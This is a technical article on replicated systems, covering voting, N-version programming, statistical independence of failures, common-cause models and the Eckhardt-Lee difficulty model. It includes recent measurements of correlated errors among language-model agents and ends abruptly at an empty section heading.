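# Independence of failures, N-version programming and common-mode faults in replicated systems

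## Replication, voting and N-version programming

A replicated system is a computer system in which several components, called replicas, do the same job so that the system keeps working when some of them fail. The replicas may be identical circuits, identical computers running one program, or programs that different people wrote for the same purpose. Usually they all receive the same input, and a voter, which can be a small circuit or a short piece of code, passes on the majority output. Railway signalling, aircraft flight controls and nuclear reactor protection all use some form of this arrangement. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) trace the idea of replication to Charles Babbage, who was probably the first person to recommend using two computers, at a time when "computer" meant a person who did calculations.

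A majority vote is reliable only if the replicas rarely fail together. Replicas that share a fault can agree on a wrong answer, as three watches will if one person sets them all to the wrong hour.

### Faults and failures

A fault is a defect in a program or component, whether or not it has caused harm. A failure is a wrong or missing output on a particular input. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues add a stage between the two called an error, which is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. In a control program that mishandles temperatures below zero, the fault exists from the day the programmer writes the line but stays dormant until the first frost. The program then computes a wrong value and holds it in memory, which is the error. If the program acts on that value, it fails. If a later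 step overwrites the value first, the program does not fail, and many errors end this way.

The scheme repeats at each level, because a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it. With replication, when one replica fails, the voter discards its output and the larger system does not fail.

### Triple modular redundancy

The simplest voting scheme, triple modular redundancy, runs three replicas and accepts the output of any two that agree. John von Neumann had the original idea. In *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) worked out how much it could improve the reliability of computers in space and military service, where nobody can make repairs during the mission. They wrote that a typical application might need a 95 per cent chance of lasting about a hundred hours, roughly the average time a computer of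 the day ran before it broke down.

Suppose that each replica fails with probability p, and that the voter never does. The vote goes wrong when at least two of the three replicas fail. The chance that one particular pair fails while the third replica works is p × p × (1 − p), and there are three such pairs, which makes 3p²(1 − p). The chance that all three fail is p³. Added together, these give

3p² − 2p³.

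For p = 0.001 the result is 0.000002998, or about three in a million. Two extra replicas have made failure more than 300 times rarer. The gain depends heavily on how good the replicas were to begin with:

| Chance that one replica fails | Chance that the vote fails | Effect of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000003 | about 334 times rarer |
| 0.01 | 0.000298 | about 34 times rarer |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 3.6 times rarer |
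| 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | more frequent |

Redundancy makes reliable parts more reliable but does not help unreliable ones. Lyons and Vanderkulk therefore recommended voting at many points in the computation, starting early. If the chance of survival decays exponentially with time, a single computer has a probability of 0.37 of running for its mean time to failure without breaking down. Three whole computers with a single vote at the end would do worse, at 0.31 by the same formula. Dividing the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, triplicating each and voting after every one raises the probability to 0.95.

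That figure assumes perfect voters. Real voters also fail, so Lyons and Vanderkulk triplicated them too. With voting circuits that are 99.9 per cent reliable, it takes 67 modules to reach the same 0.95. The highest reliability possible with this method in their example is 0.988, with about 1,000 modules. At that point, the machine has as much voting circuitry as computing circuitry and is about six times the size of the original.

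All these figures depend on using p × p as the chance that two replicas both fail. The paper explicitly lists the assumption that module failures are statistically independent, so one module's failure does not change the chances of the others failing. If the second replica always failed when the first did, the chance of both failing would be p rather than the far smaller p × p, and voting would not improve reliability.

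### Why copies of a program are different

Assuming that failures are independent is reasonable for hardware that wears out. A component burns out because of its own material and history, and an identical component on the next board has a different history. Avižienis and colleagues describe this as the reason designers use identically designed channels to guard against physical faults. Independence is still an approximation, since three boards on one power supply can all fail at once. Littlewood and colleagues remark that complete independence rarely, if ever, occurs in practice, even among hardware components.

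Because software does not wear out, it fails only when an input triggers a fault that someone introduced in the original design or a later change. A program that fails on an input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault. Failures are still described by probability because nobody can predict which inputs will arrive. A failure probability of 0.001 means that the program mishandles about one in a thousand of the inputs it receives in use.

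If three identical copies of that program run behind a voter, they all fail on the same inputs. When one of those inputs arrives, all three give the same wrong answer, so the vote goes wrong once in a thousand inputs, where the formula gives three in a million. The voter also detects no disagreement, because the wrong answer is unanimous. The same holds for a design flaw in a processor chip, which every chip of that model carries. As engineers get better at masking physical breakdowns, design faults in software and hardware make up a growing share of the failures that remain.

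Identical copies of a program can still tolerate faults that depend on timing, load or what else the machine is doing, because two machines are seldom in the same state at the same moment. Littlewood and colleagues cite operating records from Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, whose systems ran two copies of the same software on loosely coupled machines and tolerated 82 per cent of the failures that software caused. Avižienis and colleagues call faults of this kind elusive and reproducible ones solid. Identical copies do not protect against solid design faults, so Avižienis and colleagues conclude that the channels must perform the same function through separate designs and implementations, an approach called design diversity.

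### N-version programming

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis, at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed N-version programming, the best-known form of design diversity, in 1977 and 1978. Several teams each write a complete program for the same task, the system runs all N programs, and a voter chooses among their outputs. Baudry and Monperrus (2014), in *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, count N-version programming as one of the two original proposals for using diversity to limit the effect of bugs.

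N-version programming begins with a common specification, which must cover more than an ordinary one. Besides the program's function and data format, it defines cross-check points, where the versions stop and compare results. It also specifies which values each version submits at these points, how the voter compares them, and what the system does after each possible outcome. Cross-check points let the system detect a version's errors before they reach the final output. They also require every version to compute the same intermediate values.

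Two or more teams then write their versions from this document without talking to one another. The project may let each team choose its own methods, in the hope that natural variation between people will keep them from making identical mistakes. Or it may impose differences, a policy called forced diversity, for instance by assigning each team a different programming language or algorithm.

Finally, the versions run together under a supervising program, which gives them the same inputs, synchronizes them, collects their values at each cross-check point and applies the decision rule. The simplest rule is a majority vote.

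The modules that Lyons and Vanderkulk voted on each gave a single binary output, so two wrong modules always agreed with each other. Programs output numbers or longer results, so two versions can both be wrong and still disagree, which leaves a three-version system with three different answers and no majority. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the application. An aircraft in flight needs an answer, but a reactor can shut down, so designers of systems like reactors often use just two versions and have the system take the safe action whenever they disagree.

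Chen and Avižienis based the method on the conjecture that if the programming efforts are independent, identical faults will be much less likely to occur in two or more versions. Avižienis later called this the "fundamental conjecture" of the approach and wrote that the approach's effectiveness depends on the conjecture being true. In 1984 he also suggested that by combining versions that had not gone through the usual verification and validation, "we may be able to decrease cost while increasing reliability", since several cheap programs and a voter would replace one expensive program. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (Knight and Leveson, 1990) collects this and several similar statements.

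The recovery block, the other original proposal, runs one version at a time and applies an acceptance test to its output. If the output fails the test, the system restores the earlier state and tries another version. *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance* (Randell, 1978) presents the recovery block, like N-version programming, as a way to handle residual design faults as well as occasional hardware failures. According to Avižienis, the two methods differ mainly in how the system judges results. An N-version voter looks for agreement and can be generic, whereas each service needs a new acceptance test.

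### Byzantine faults

The discussion so far has assumed that a faulty replica sends the same output to every recipient. In a network of computers, however, there may be no central voter. Each replica then collects messages from the others and works out the majority itself, and a faulty replica can send different values to different neighbours. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates this with generals who surround a city and must agree, by messenger, on whether to attack. Some of the generals are traitors, who may say anything to anyone. A Byzantine fault is one that lets a replica behave arbitrarily, including by stopping, giving wrong answers, sending conflicting messages or acting as an intelligent saboteur would.

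Three replicas that exchange ordinary unsigned messages cannot survive one Byzantine fault. Suppose the commander orders a lieutenant to attack, but the other lieutenant reports that the order was to retreat. The first lieutenant cannot tell from the messages which of the two is lying. With unsigned messages, a system needs 3f + 1 replicas to survive f Byzantine ones, where f is the system's fault threshold, so it needs four replicas for one fault and seven for two. Before *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980), people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one faulty one. The paper also showed that 2f + 1 replicas are enough if the messages are signed, because a faulty replica then cannot misreport what another one sent.

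The 3f + 1 rule covers every possible behaviour of the f faulty replicas, including collusion, so it needs no theory of how programs go wrong. But the guarantee lapses if more than f replicas are faulty, and the rule includes no estimate of how probable that is. For example, four copies of one program satisfy the rule for f = 1, but an input that triggers a bug in the program makes all four faulty.

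### Independent development and independent failure

Writers on this subject use "independent" in two senses, which has caused much confusion. Littlewood and colleagues complain of the word's "profligate" use and point out that only the statistical sense has a formal definition.

Independent development means that the teams do not communicate, which a project manager can arrange and check. There is still some contact, because when one team finds a mistake in the specification, the managers send the correction to all of them. Keeping the teams apart does not ensure that their programs fail independently, which means that, over the inputs the system meets in use, the failure of one version does not change the probability that another fails.

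Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, distinguishes two assumptions. The weaker is that separate development produces different faults and so reduces coincident failures, in which two or more versions fail on the same input. The "much stronger" one is that the versions fail independently, so that the chance of both failing is the product of their separate chances. The weaker assumption can hold even when the stronger is badly wrong. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, independence predicts that both will fail on one input in a million. If they actually fail together on one in 50,000, adding the second version is still a fiftyfold improvement over a single program, but multiplying the probabilities understates the rate of joint failure by a factor of twenty.

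The original conjecture is of the weaker kind and gives no figure. Knight and Leveson objected that nobody can test a claim that something is "not likely" unless its author says how unlikely. Statistical independence is testable, and they had tested it in an experiment published in 1986. They also insisted on counting the cases where two versions fail on the same input, because a voter works on outputs. Two programs can fail on the same input even when the mistakes in their code are different.

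## What independence of failures means and how it is measured

Two replicas fail independently when the chance that both fail equals the product of their separate chances. If P(A) is the probability that replica A fails on an input drawn from those the system meets in use, the condition is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

If A and B fail independently, B fails just as often on the inputs where A fails as on inputs in general. The dependence is positive if B fails more often on those inputs and negative if it fails less often.

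Whether two versions of a program fail independently depends on how much the sets of inputs on which they fail overlap. Suppose a system meets 10,000 equally likely inputs and each version fails on 100 of them. The versions fail independently if exactly one input is in both sets, since 1/100 × 1/100 is 1/10,000. If they shared all 100, they would be no better than identical copies. If they shared none, the dependence would be negative, which Littlewood and colleagues consider even better than independence. Bishop describes an example of negative dependence from the Project on Diverse Software, in which teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote programs for a reactor protection system. A fault in one program could only produce a wrong 1 on a certain output, and a fault in the matching part of another program could only produce a wrong 0. Since the correct output is always either 0 or 1, the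 two faults could never cause a failure on the same input.

Independence also depends on the mix of inputs, which reliability engineers call the operational profile. Suppose the one input on which both versions fail arrives one time in 100 instead of one time in 10,000, while the others stay equally likely. With no change to either program, each version now fails about 2 per cent of the time and both fail together 1 per cent of the time, about 25 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

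### Three or more replicas

With more than two replicas, the product rule must hold for every pair, trio and larger group. That is 2^N − N − 1 conditions for N replicas, or four for three replicas and 1,013 for ten. Checking only the pairs is much easier, but it is not enough to determine how often a majority fails.

Let A and B each fail with probability 1/2, independently, and add a third component, C, that also fails half the time. C might fail independently of the other two. It might instead fail exactly when one of A and B fails and the other works, or exactly when A and B do the same thing, whether that is failing or working. In the last two cases A and B together determine C completely. Yet someone who knows only that A has failed still cannot predict C, because the answer turns on B, which is as uncertain as before. Every pair is therefore independent in all three cases, but the votes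 come out very differently:

| When C fails | Chance that all three fail | Chance that the majority fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of A and B | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When exactly one of A and B fails | 0 | 3/4 |
| When both or neither of A and B fail | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In the second row failures always come in twos, which is the worst pattern for a vote among three. In the third row they come singly, where the voter masks them, or all at once. The general relation is

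P(majority fails) = P(A and B) + P(A and C) + P(B and C) − 2 × P(all three).

Adding the probabilities that each pair of replicas fails together counts every triple failure three times, so twice the probability of a triple failure must be subtracted. If the pair probabilities are fixed, a higher probability of triple failure makes the vote more reliable, because the same pairwise failures occur on fewer inputs.

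Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured failures in teams of AI agents. If three agents each failed 39 per cent of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote among them would fail 34 per cent of the time. One joint distribution that fits the pairwise measurements gives a rate of about 37 per cent, but the paper warns that the agents' failure rates and pairwise correlation do not determine how often the vote fails.

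For replicas that rarely fail, the uncertainty about the vote is smaller. If each fails once in a thousand inputs and every pair is independent, the vote fails between one and three times in a million, depending on how often all three fail together. The chance that all three fail is much less certain. It can be anything from zero to one in a million, and full independence would make it one in a billion. Pairwise independence is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable if it needs only one of its three replicas to work.

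### A cause that strikes every replica

Reliability engineers have a simple model for components that usually fail separately but sometimes fail together. It splits each replica's failure probability p into two parts. A fraction β (beta) comes from causes that strike all the replicas at once, and the rest comes from causes that strike each replica independently. With three replicas and a perfect voter, the chance of system failure is roughly

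βp + 3 × ((1 − β)p)².

Take p = 0.001 and let a tenth of the failures be shared. The first term is 0.0001. The second is 0.0000024, a little below the 0.000003 of a system with no shared causes. Voting now makes failure about ten times rarer than it is for a single replica, where the independent calculation promised 334 times. Further replicas reduce only the second term:

| Replicas | Shared term | Independent term |
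|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0000024 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 0.000000007 |
| 7 | 0.0001 | 0.00000000002 |

Adding replicas can make system failure at most 1/β times rarer than the failure of a single replica. Shared causes also matter more as the individual replicas become more reliable. For three replicas, the two terms are equal when β is about 3p. If p is 0.001, the system fails twice as often as the independent formula predicts when only three failures in a thousand are shared. If p is 0.00001, three shared failures in a hundred thousand have the same effect.

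This beta-factor model goes back to Fleming's *Reliability model for common mode failures in redundant safety systems* (1974). Nuclear engineers had particular reason to want such a model because, in the reactor protection systems studied in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures* (Apostolakis, 1975), common-mode failure of the redundant channels was orders of magnitude more likely than failure by chance alone.

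The model is simple because it assumes that the replicas are alike and that a shared cause affects all of them. Later variants, such as the alpha-factor model, have separate parameters for causes that affect two replicas, three replicas and so on. Models of separately written programs need parameters like these, because in the four experiments for which Bishop tabulates similar faults, with between 6 and 27 versions each, no such fault appeared in more than five versions.

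*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the model to replicas of unequal quality. Three language models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency, list the hazard statements for a substance, and vote on each statement. A cause that makes all three fail cannot occur more often than the best one fails, so the shared part is a fraction of the best model's failure probability. The best model did not fail in 90 runs, so raising this fraction from zero to one increased the upper estimate of system failure only from 6.1 to 7.1 per cent. Most of the estimated risk came from the two weaker models failing together, and the adapted model has no term for a cause that affects only those two. The paper also gives the voter its own failure probability, which acts like a shared cause. If the voter fails on 5 per cent of inputs, so does the system, regardless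 of the number of agents.

### Measures of dependence

For two replicas, A and B, the usual measures start from four counts: the number of inputs on which both failed, only A failed, only B failed, and neither failed.

The most direct measure divides the observed rate of coincident failures by the rate that independence predicts. Bishop calls this ratio the dependency factor. It is 1 under independence, and experimenters can extend it to many versions by counting the inputs on which at least two fail. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 such inputs in a million tests of 48 program versions written by AI agents. Independence predicted about 115, so the ratio is 3.7. The excess is 29 standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it. But the number of standard deviations depends on the number of tests as well as the strength of the dependence. Ten times as many tests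 with the same ratio would give about 92 standard deviations.

The maximum ratio depends on how often the replicas fail. Two identical copies that fail on one input in a thousand have a ratio of 1,000, while two that fail on half their inputs have a ratio of only 2. A ratio of 3.7 would therefore be small at the first failure rate and impossible at the second.

The correlation coefficient φ (phi) puts dependence on a fixed scale:

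φ = (P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)) / √(P(A)(1 − P(A)) × P(B)(1 − P(B))).

The coefficient φ is 0 when two versions fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs, so it can reach 1 only if both fail equally often. If A fails on 1 per cent of inputs, B fails on 10 per cent, and B fails every time A does, then B gives no protection against A's failures, yet φ is only 0.30.

The odds ratio avoids this limit. The odds of a failure are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The odds ratio compares B's odds of failing when A has failed with B's odds of failing when A has worked, and equals

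(both failed × neither failed) / (only A failed × only B failed).

Researchers usually report the odds ratio's natural logarithm, which is 0 under independence. Yule's Q, another common measure, rescales the odds ratio to a range from −1 to 1.

These measures can rank two pairs of programs differently by dependence. The first pair below has the failure rates used earlier to illustrate Bishop's two assumptions, and the programs in the second pair are much less reliable.

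| | Reliable pair | Unreliable pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each version fails | 0.001 | 0.3 |
| Chance that both fail | 0.00002 | 0.15 |
| Observed rate ÷ expected rate | 20 | 1.7 |
| φ | 0.019 | 0.29 |
| Log odds ratio | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The reliable pair's φ of 0.019 could suggest that its versions are practically independent, but they fail together twenty times as often as independent versions would. Bhardwaj and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in their own data, and again on two other systems for running the models. They therefore prefer the log odds ratio, which stays the same if every count in a row or column of the two-by-two table is multiplied by the same factor. For two copies of one language model, where the first handed its work to the second, they measured a log odds ratio of 6.66, which means the second copy's odds of failing were about 780 times as high when the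 first had failed. Both copies failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed.

The log odds ratio does not measure how often two versions fail together, which a system designer needs to know. It is also infinite when one version fails only on inputs where the other also fails, which can happen by chance when the versions are reliable and few failures are recorded. None of the measures so far depends on whether the wrong outputs match. Researchers on language models use a separate measure for this, called error agreement.

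The effective number describes a whole group. If N members vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ (rho), the variance of their average is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times what it would be for N independent members. The group's average therefore varies as much as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent members. With ten members and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number is 10/3.7, or 2.7. A hundred members bring it only to 3.3, because it can never exceed 1/ρ.

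The effective number of replicas is useful for an average of estimates but can mislead about a vote. In the beta-factor example, with p = 0.001 and a tenth of failures shared, φ is about 0.1 and the effective number falls only from 3 to 2.5, yet the vote fails 34 times as often as it would with independent replicas. The effective number is based on the variance of an average, which reflects ordinary fluctuation, whereas a majority failure in a reliable system is a rare extreme. In the example of A, B and C, the effective number is exactly 3 in every case, although the majority fails half, three quarters or a quarter of the time.

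In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) use a different effective number, based on joint failure. It is the number of independent members, each as accurate as the real ones, that would all fail together as often as the group does. It equals the logarithm of the chance that all fail divided by the logarithm of the chance that one fails. By this measure the same beta-factor trio is worth 1.33 independent replicas. In one experiment, three copies of the language model Claude Opus 5.5 judged which signalling convention a partner in a card game was using. When the copies had evidence about the partner, a single copy was wrong 11 per cent of the time and all three were wrong together 9 per cent of the time, which makes the three copies worth 1.11 independent ones. This number suits a system that fails only when every member fails. It does not determine how often a majority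 fails either.

### Common causes and failures that spread

Two replicas can fail together because of a shared cause or because one replica's failure causes the other's. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for Conducting Common Cause Failure Analysis in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992) reserves the term common-cause failure for multiple failures with a shared root cause. Such causes include a common-mode fault in several programs, a shared power supply, and a technician who makes the same error on every channel. In lecture slides on dependent failures, Zio (2025) gives the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant as an example of common-cause failure and contrasts it with the 2003 blackout in northeastern North America. The blackout was a cascading failure, in which components share a load. When one stops, the others have to carry more and become more likely to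 fail.

Failures that spread between replicas and mistakes that replicas share call for different defences. Barriers between replicas, separate power supplies and checks on incoming messages can stop a failure from spreading, but they don't protect against a shared mistake, because two programs that contain it will fail on the same input even if they run on different continents.

The four counts look the same in either case, so an experimenter has to control what passes between the replicas. When one agent works from another's output, the second may fail because the first gave it something wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues studied this kind of handoff, but they also ran agents on parallel branches that met only at a fixed merging step, so the agents could not pass mistakes to each other. There too, the association between failures fell when a different model replaced one of two identical ones,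 and mistakes passed between agents cannot explain that drop.

Sometimes the classification depends on where one draws the boundary of the replicated part. In the chemical-hazard system of Tunctürk and colleagues, one agent finds the page for a substance, a second captures it as images, and a third reads the images. Only the reading stage is replicated, with three replicas. If the first agent finds the wrong page, its error spreads down the chain, but for the three readers it is a common cause, and they can all read the wrong page correctly and agree on the result.

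### Chains, where dependence helps

Positive dependence between failures makes a system less reliable when its replicas back each other up. It makes a system more reliable when every part must succeed, because failures that coincide spoil fewer runs than the same number of failures spread out. Beaumaster and Schrater illustrate this with two judgements, each wrong 20 per cent of the time. A system that fails only when both are wrong fails 4 per cent of the time if the errors are independent and 20 per cent if they always coincide. A system that fails when either is wrong fails 36 per cent of the time if the errors are independent and 20 per cent if they always coincide.

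Bhardwaj and colleagues show that, for two components, multiplying the separate probabilities understates a chain's chance of success by the covariance of the failures, which is the numerator of φ. The same multiplication understates a redundant pair's chance of failing together by the same amount. It therefore underestimates the reliability of a chain and overestimates that of a redundant pair.

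Both effects appear in the two-version reactor system, which shuts the plant down whenever the versions disagree. A dangerous failure requires both versions to be wrong in the same way, while a needless shutdown requires only one to be wrong. If the versions share more of their failures, dangerous failures become more frequent and needless shutdowns become rarer. Two identical copies would interrupt production least often, so a low shutdown rate does not show that the system is safe.

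## Why separately written programs fail on the same inputs

Separately written programs can fail on the same inputs simply because some inputs are harder to program for than others. Most teams that write a calendar program will handle an ordinary Tuesday correctly, and their mistakes will cluster around 29 February, even if the teams never talk to one another. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, used a probability model of this effect to prove that versions from isolated teams fail independently, on average, only if every input is equally hard.

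### The Eckhardt-Lee model

The model treats both the inputs and the program versions as random. The system receives inputs according to its operational profile, and each version is a random draw from the population of programs that teams might write for the task. This population can be imaginary, such as the programs a manager would collect by repeating the same project thousands of times with different teams.

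The difficulty function, θ(x), is the share of the programs a team might write that fail on input x, which is also the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. If θ(x) is 0.1, a tenth of the programs fail on x, even if no programmer noticed that x was hard. Each finished program either fails on x or doesn't, so the probability comes from not knowing which program a team will write.

Suppose that two teams work in complete isolation, which in the model means that the draw of one version has no effect on the draw of the other. On a fixed input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². For an input that arrives at random, the model averages these probabilities over the operational profile. One version fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x), and both fail with probability E[θ²], the average of its square. Since the variance of any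 quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If failures were independent, the probability that two versions both fail on an input would be (E[θ])². The actual probability is (E[θ])² plus the variance of θ, which cannot be negative and is zero only if θ(x) is the same for every input that can arrive. Otherwise, an average pair of versions fails together more often than independence predicts.

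Take a task for which θ(x) is 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and 0 on the rest. One version fails with probability 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. Two versions fail together with probability 0.1² × 0.01, or 0.0001. Independence predicts 0.001², or 0.000001, which is a hundred times too low. If the first version has failed, the input must be one of the hard 1 per cent, and on those inputs the second version fails one time in ten. The general formula is

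P(second fails, given that the first failed) = E[θ] + Var(θ) / E[θ].

Isolating the teams makes their versions fail independently on each input taken separately. Littlewood and colleagues remark that even advocates of design diversity might regard this as an unattainable ideal, yet it does not make failures independent over a mixture of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Each coin shows tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under the other. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, although neither coin affects the other.

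Low difficulty does not imply independence. If θ(x) were 0.6 on every input, the versions would be nearly useless but would fail independently. In the earlier example, every program is right on the same 99 per cent of inputs, and failures are dependent because the remaining inputs are harder. Good programs are likely to show this pattern, so Eckhardt and Lee thought it unreasonable to expect constant difficulty in most applications.

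### Voting among N versions

For a majority vote among an odd number of versions, N, the same reasoning gives

P(vote fails) = E[ Σ C(N, k) θᵏ (1 − θ)ᴺ⁻ᵏ ], with k running from (N + 1)/2 to N.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N versions fail. With three versions the formula becomes E[3θ² − 2θ³], the triple-redundancy formula of Lyons and Vanderkulk calculated for each input and then averaged. Using the ordinary formula with the versions' average failure probability means assuming that every input is equally hard.

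In the example with θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, a vote of three fails with probability 0.028 × 0.01, or 0.00028. Failure is 3.6 times rarer than for a single version, but the ordinary formula gives 334 times. If θ is 0.6 on the same 1 per cent, a single version fails with probability 0.006 and a vote of three fails with probability 0.648 × 0.01, or 0.00648. Voting makes this system slightly worse, even though each version is right 99.4 per cent of the time, because most programs are wrong on the hard inputs and so the majority usually is too. The ordinary formula gives a failure rate 56 times lower than that of a single version.

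If θ(x) never exceeds 0.5, voting cannot make the average system worse, and adding versions never hurts. Eckhardt and Lee also prove a more general condition, which allows θ(x) to exceed 0.5 on some inputs as long as they are outweighed by inputs where it is equally far below 0.5. When θ(x) is above 0.5 on some inputs and below it on others, there can be a best number of versions. The table gives the expected number of failures per million inputs for the two examples combined, with θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and θ = 0.6 on a further 0.1 per cent.

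| Versions | Failures where θ = 0.1 | Failures where θ = 0.6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 280 | 648 | 928 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 682.6 | 768.2 |
| 7 | 27.3 | 710.2 | 737.5 |
| 9 | 8.9 | 733.4 | 742.3 |
| Very many | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Adding versions, up to a total of seven, gains more on the easier inputs than it loses on the harder ones. Beyond seven, the loss is larger than the gain. Eckhardt and Lee found that seven was also the best number of versions in one of their examples. Even with very many versions, the vote still fails on every input that more than half the population gets wrong, and on half of the inputs that exactly half the population gets wrong.

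Even without such inputs, high reliability takes many versions. In another of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, θ(x) never exceeds 0.1, 98.98 per cent of inputs cause no program to fail, and a single version fails about twice in 10,000. Using five versions makes failure about 100 times rarer, whereas independence predicts more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting the failure probability below one in a billion takes 17 versions instead of the five that independence predicts.

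Eckhardt and Lee had no data on θ and invented these distributions, so the figures show what can happen and are not estimates for real software. They also counted the system as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if the wrong outputs differed. This is too pessimistic for a system that can stop safely when its versions disagree.

### Different methods for different teams

In the Eckhardt-Lee model all the teams draw from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to forced diversity, in which each prescribed development method has its own population of programs and its own difficulty function. For one version from method A and one from method B,

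P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. With a single method, the covariance becomes the variance, and the formula is Eckhardt and Lee's.

The covariance is negative if, for example, method A has θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs, method B has θ = 0.1 on a different 1 per cent, and both have θ = 0 elsewhere. Each version fails on average once in a thousand inputs, but no input can make both fail. The covariance is −0.000001, which exactly cancels the independent term.

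Even a small overlap between the inputs that are hard for each method can make versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Suppose each method has θ = 0.09 on its own hard inputs and 0.01 on the other's. Each version still fails once in a thousand, but the pair fails together with probability 0.000018, which is 18 times the figure under independence. For two versions from the same method, the probability would be 0.000082. The covariance is positive because the remaining 98 per cent of inputs are easy for both methods. To match independence in this example, each method's chance of failing on the other's hard inputs would have to be about 0.0005, half its average over all inputs.

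Littlewood and Miller found that the correlation was positive for the versions from Knight and Leveson's experiment and negative for programs from a study of deliberately seeded errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call a rather contrived case. They see no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application. Engineers sometimes go beyond using different programming methods and have two channels measure different physical quantities, such as temperature and pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude in *A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (1999) that claims of independence are unrealistic even then.

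Forced diversity can still be worthwhile without reaching independence. Salako (2012), in *Extensions to Models of Coincident Failure in Multiversion Software*, gives a short proof that a mixed pair does at least as well as the average of the two unmixed pairs:

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

The inequality holds because the average of (θ_A − θ_B)² cannot be negative. A manager with no reason to prefer either method should therefore use both, but one who knows that one method is much better may do best to use it twice. Suppose method A has θ = 0.1 on 1 per cent of inputs and θ = 0 on the rest, while method B has θ = 0.15 on those same inputs and 0.5 on another 1 per cent. Most of B's failures occur on inputs where A never fails, but a version from each method will still fail together with probability 0.00015, compared with 0.0001 for two versions from A.

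For systems that fail only when every version fails, Littlewood and Miller proved that, other things being equal, it is best to spread the versions as evenly as possible over the available development methods. With five versions and three methods, two methods should produce two versions each and the third should produce one.

No such simple rule holds for a majority vote among three versions. Littlewood and colleagues note that mixing methods can even make the vote worse. For example, the hard inputs might fall into three groups, each 1 per cent of all inputs. Method A has θ = 0.9 on groups 1 and 2, method B on groups 2 and 3, and method C on groups 3 and 1, and θ is 0 everywhere else. A single version from any of these methods fails with probability 0.018. Three versions from method A produce a wrong majority with probability 0.01944, and one version from each method does so with probability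 0.0243. The mixed trio can fail on more inputs, and on each of those inputs two of its three versions are usually wrong. It does worse only when the hard inputs are extremely hard. With θ = 0.1 in place of 0.9, the mixed trio would fail with probability 0.0003 and three versions from method A with probability 0.00056.

### Teams that influence each other

Both models assume that the choice of one program has no effect on the choice of the other, which Salako calls the independent sampling assumption. But real teams may have attended the same courses, use the same reference books and answer to the same management.

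In the Eckhardt-Lee model, θ(x) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on input x, and it already accounts for some shared influences. If every team that could take the job learned the same flawed formula, θ(x) is higher on the inputs where the formula matters, but two teams' programs can still fail independently on each of those inputs. An influence that varies from project to project but reaches both teams when it occurs creates further dependence. Suppose there is an even chance that the company library stocks a misleading textbook. If it does, each team's program fails on x with probability 0.2, independently of the other, and otherwise neither fails. Over many projects θ(x) is 0.1, so the model gives 0.01 as the chance that both fail on x. The true chance is half of 0.2², or 0.02.

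Salako extends the models to cases like this by treating the versions as independent only once the shared influence is known. In the textbook example, the extra 0.01 is also a variance of the failure probability, but across projects instead of inputs. If the textbook had the same effect on every hard input of the first example, the pair would fail together with probability 0.0002 instead of 0.0001. Versions from teams that share such influences can therefore have a higher probability of failing together than the Eckhardt-Lee figure.

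Contact between teams can also help. Advocates of strict separation argue that teams who talk will pass on mistakes or start to see the problem the same way. Salako counters that one team may also correct another's error, which makes each version more reliable but the versions more alike. Contact could therefore raise or lower the chance of joint failure. A manager can also deliberately make the teams' choices depend on each other, for example by letting them pick their own algorithms as long as they pick different ones for the same inputs. If their mistakes then fall on different inputs, the chance that both versions fail on x could be below θ(x)², which isolated teams with the same difficulty function cannot achieve.

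### Averages and particular pairs

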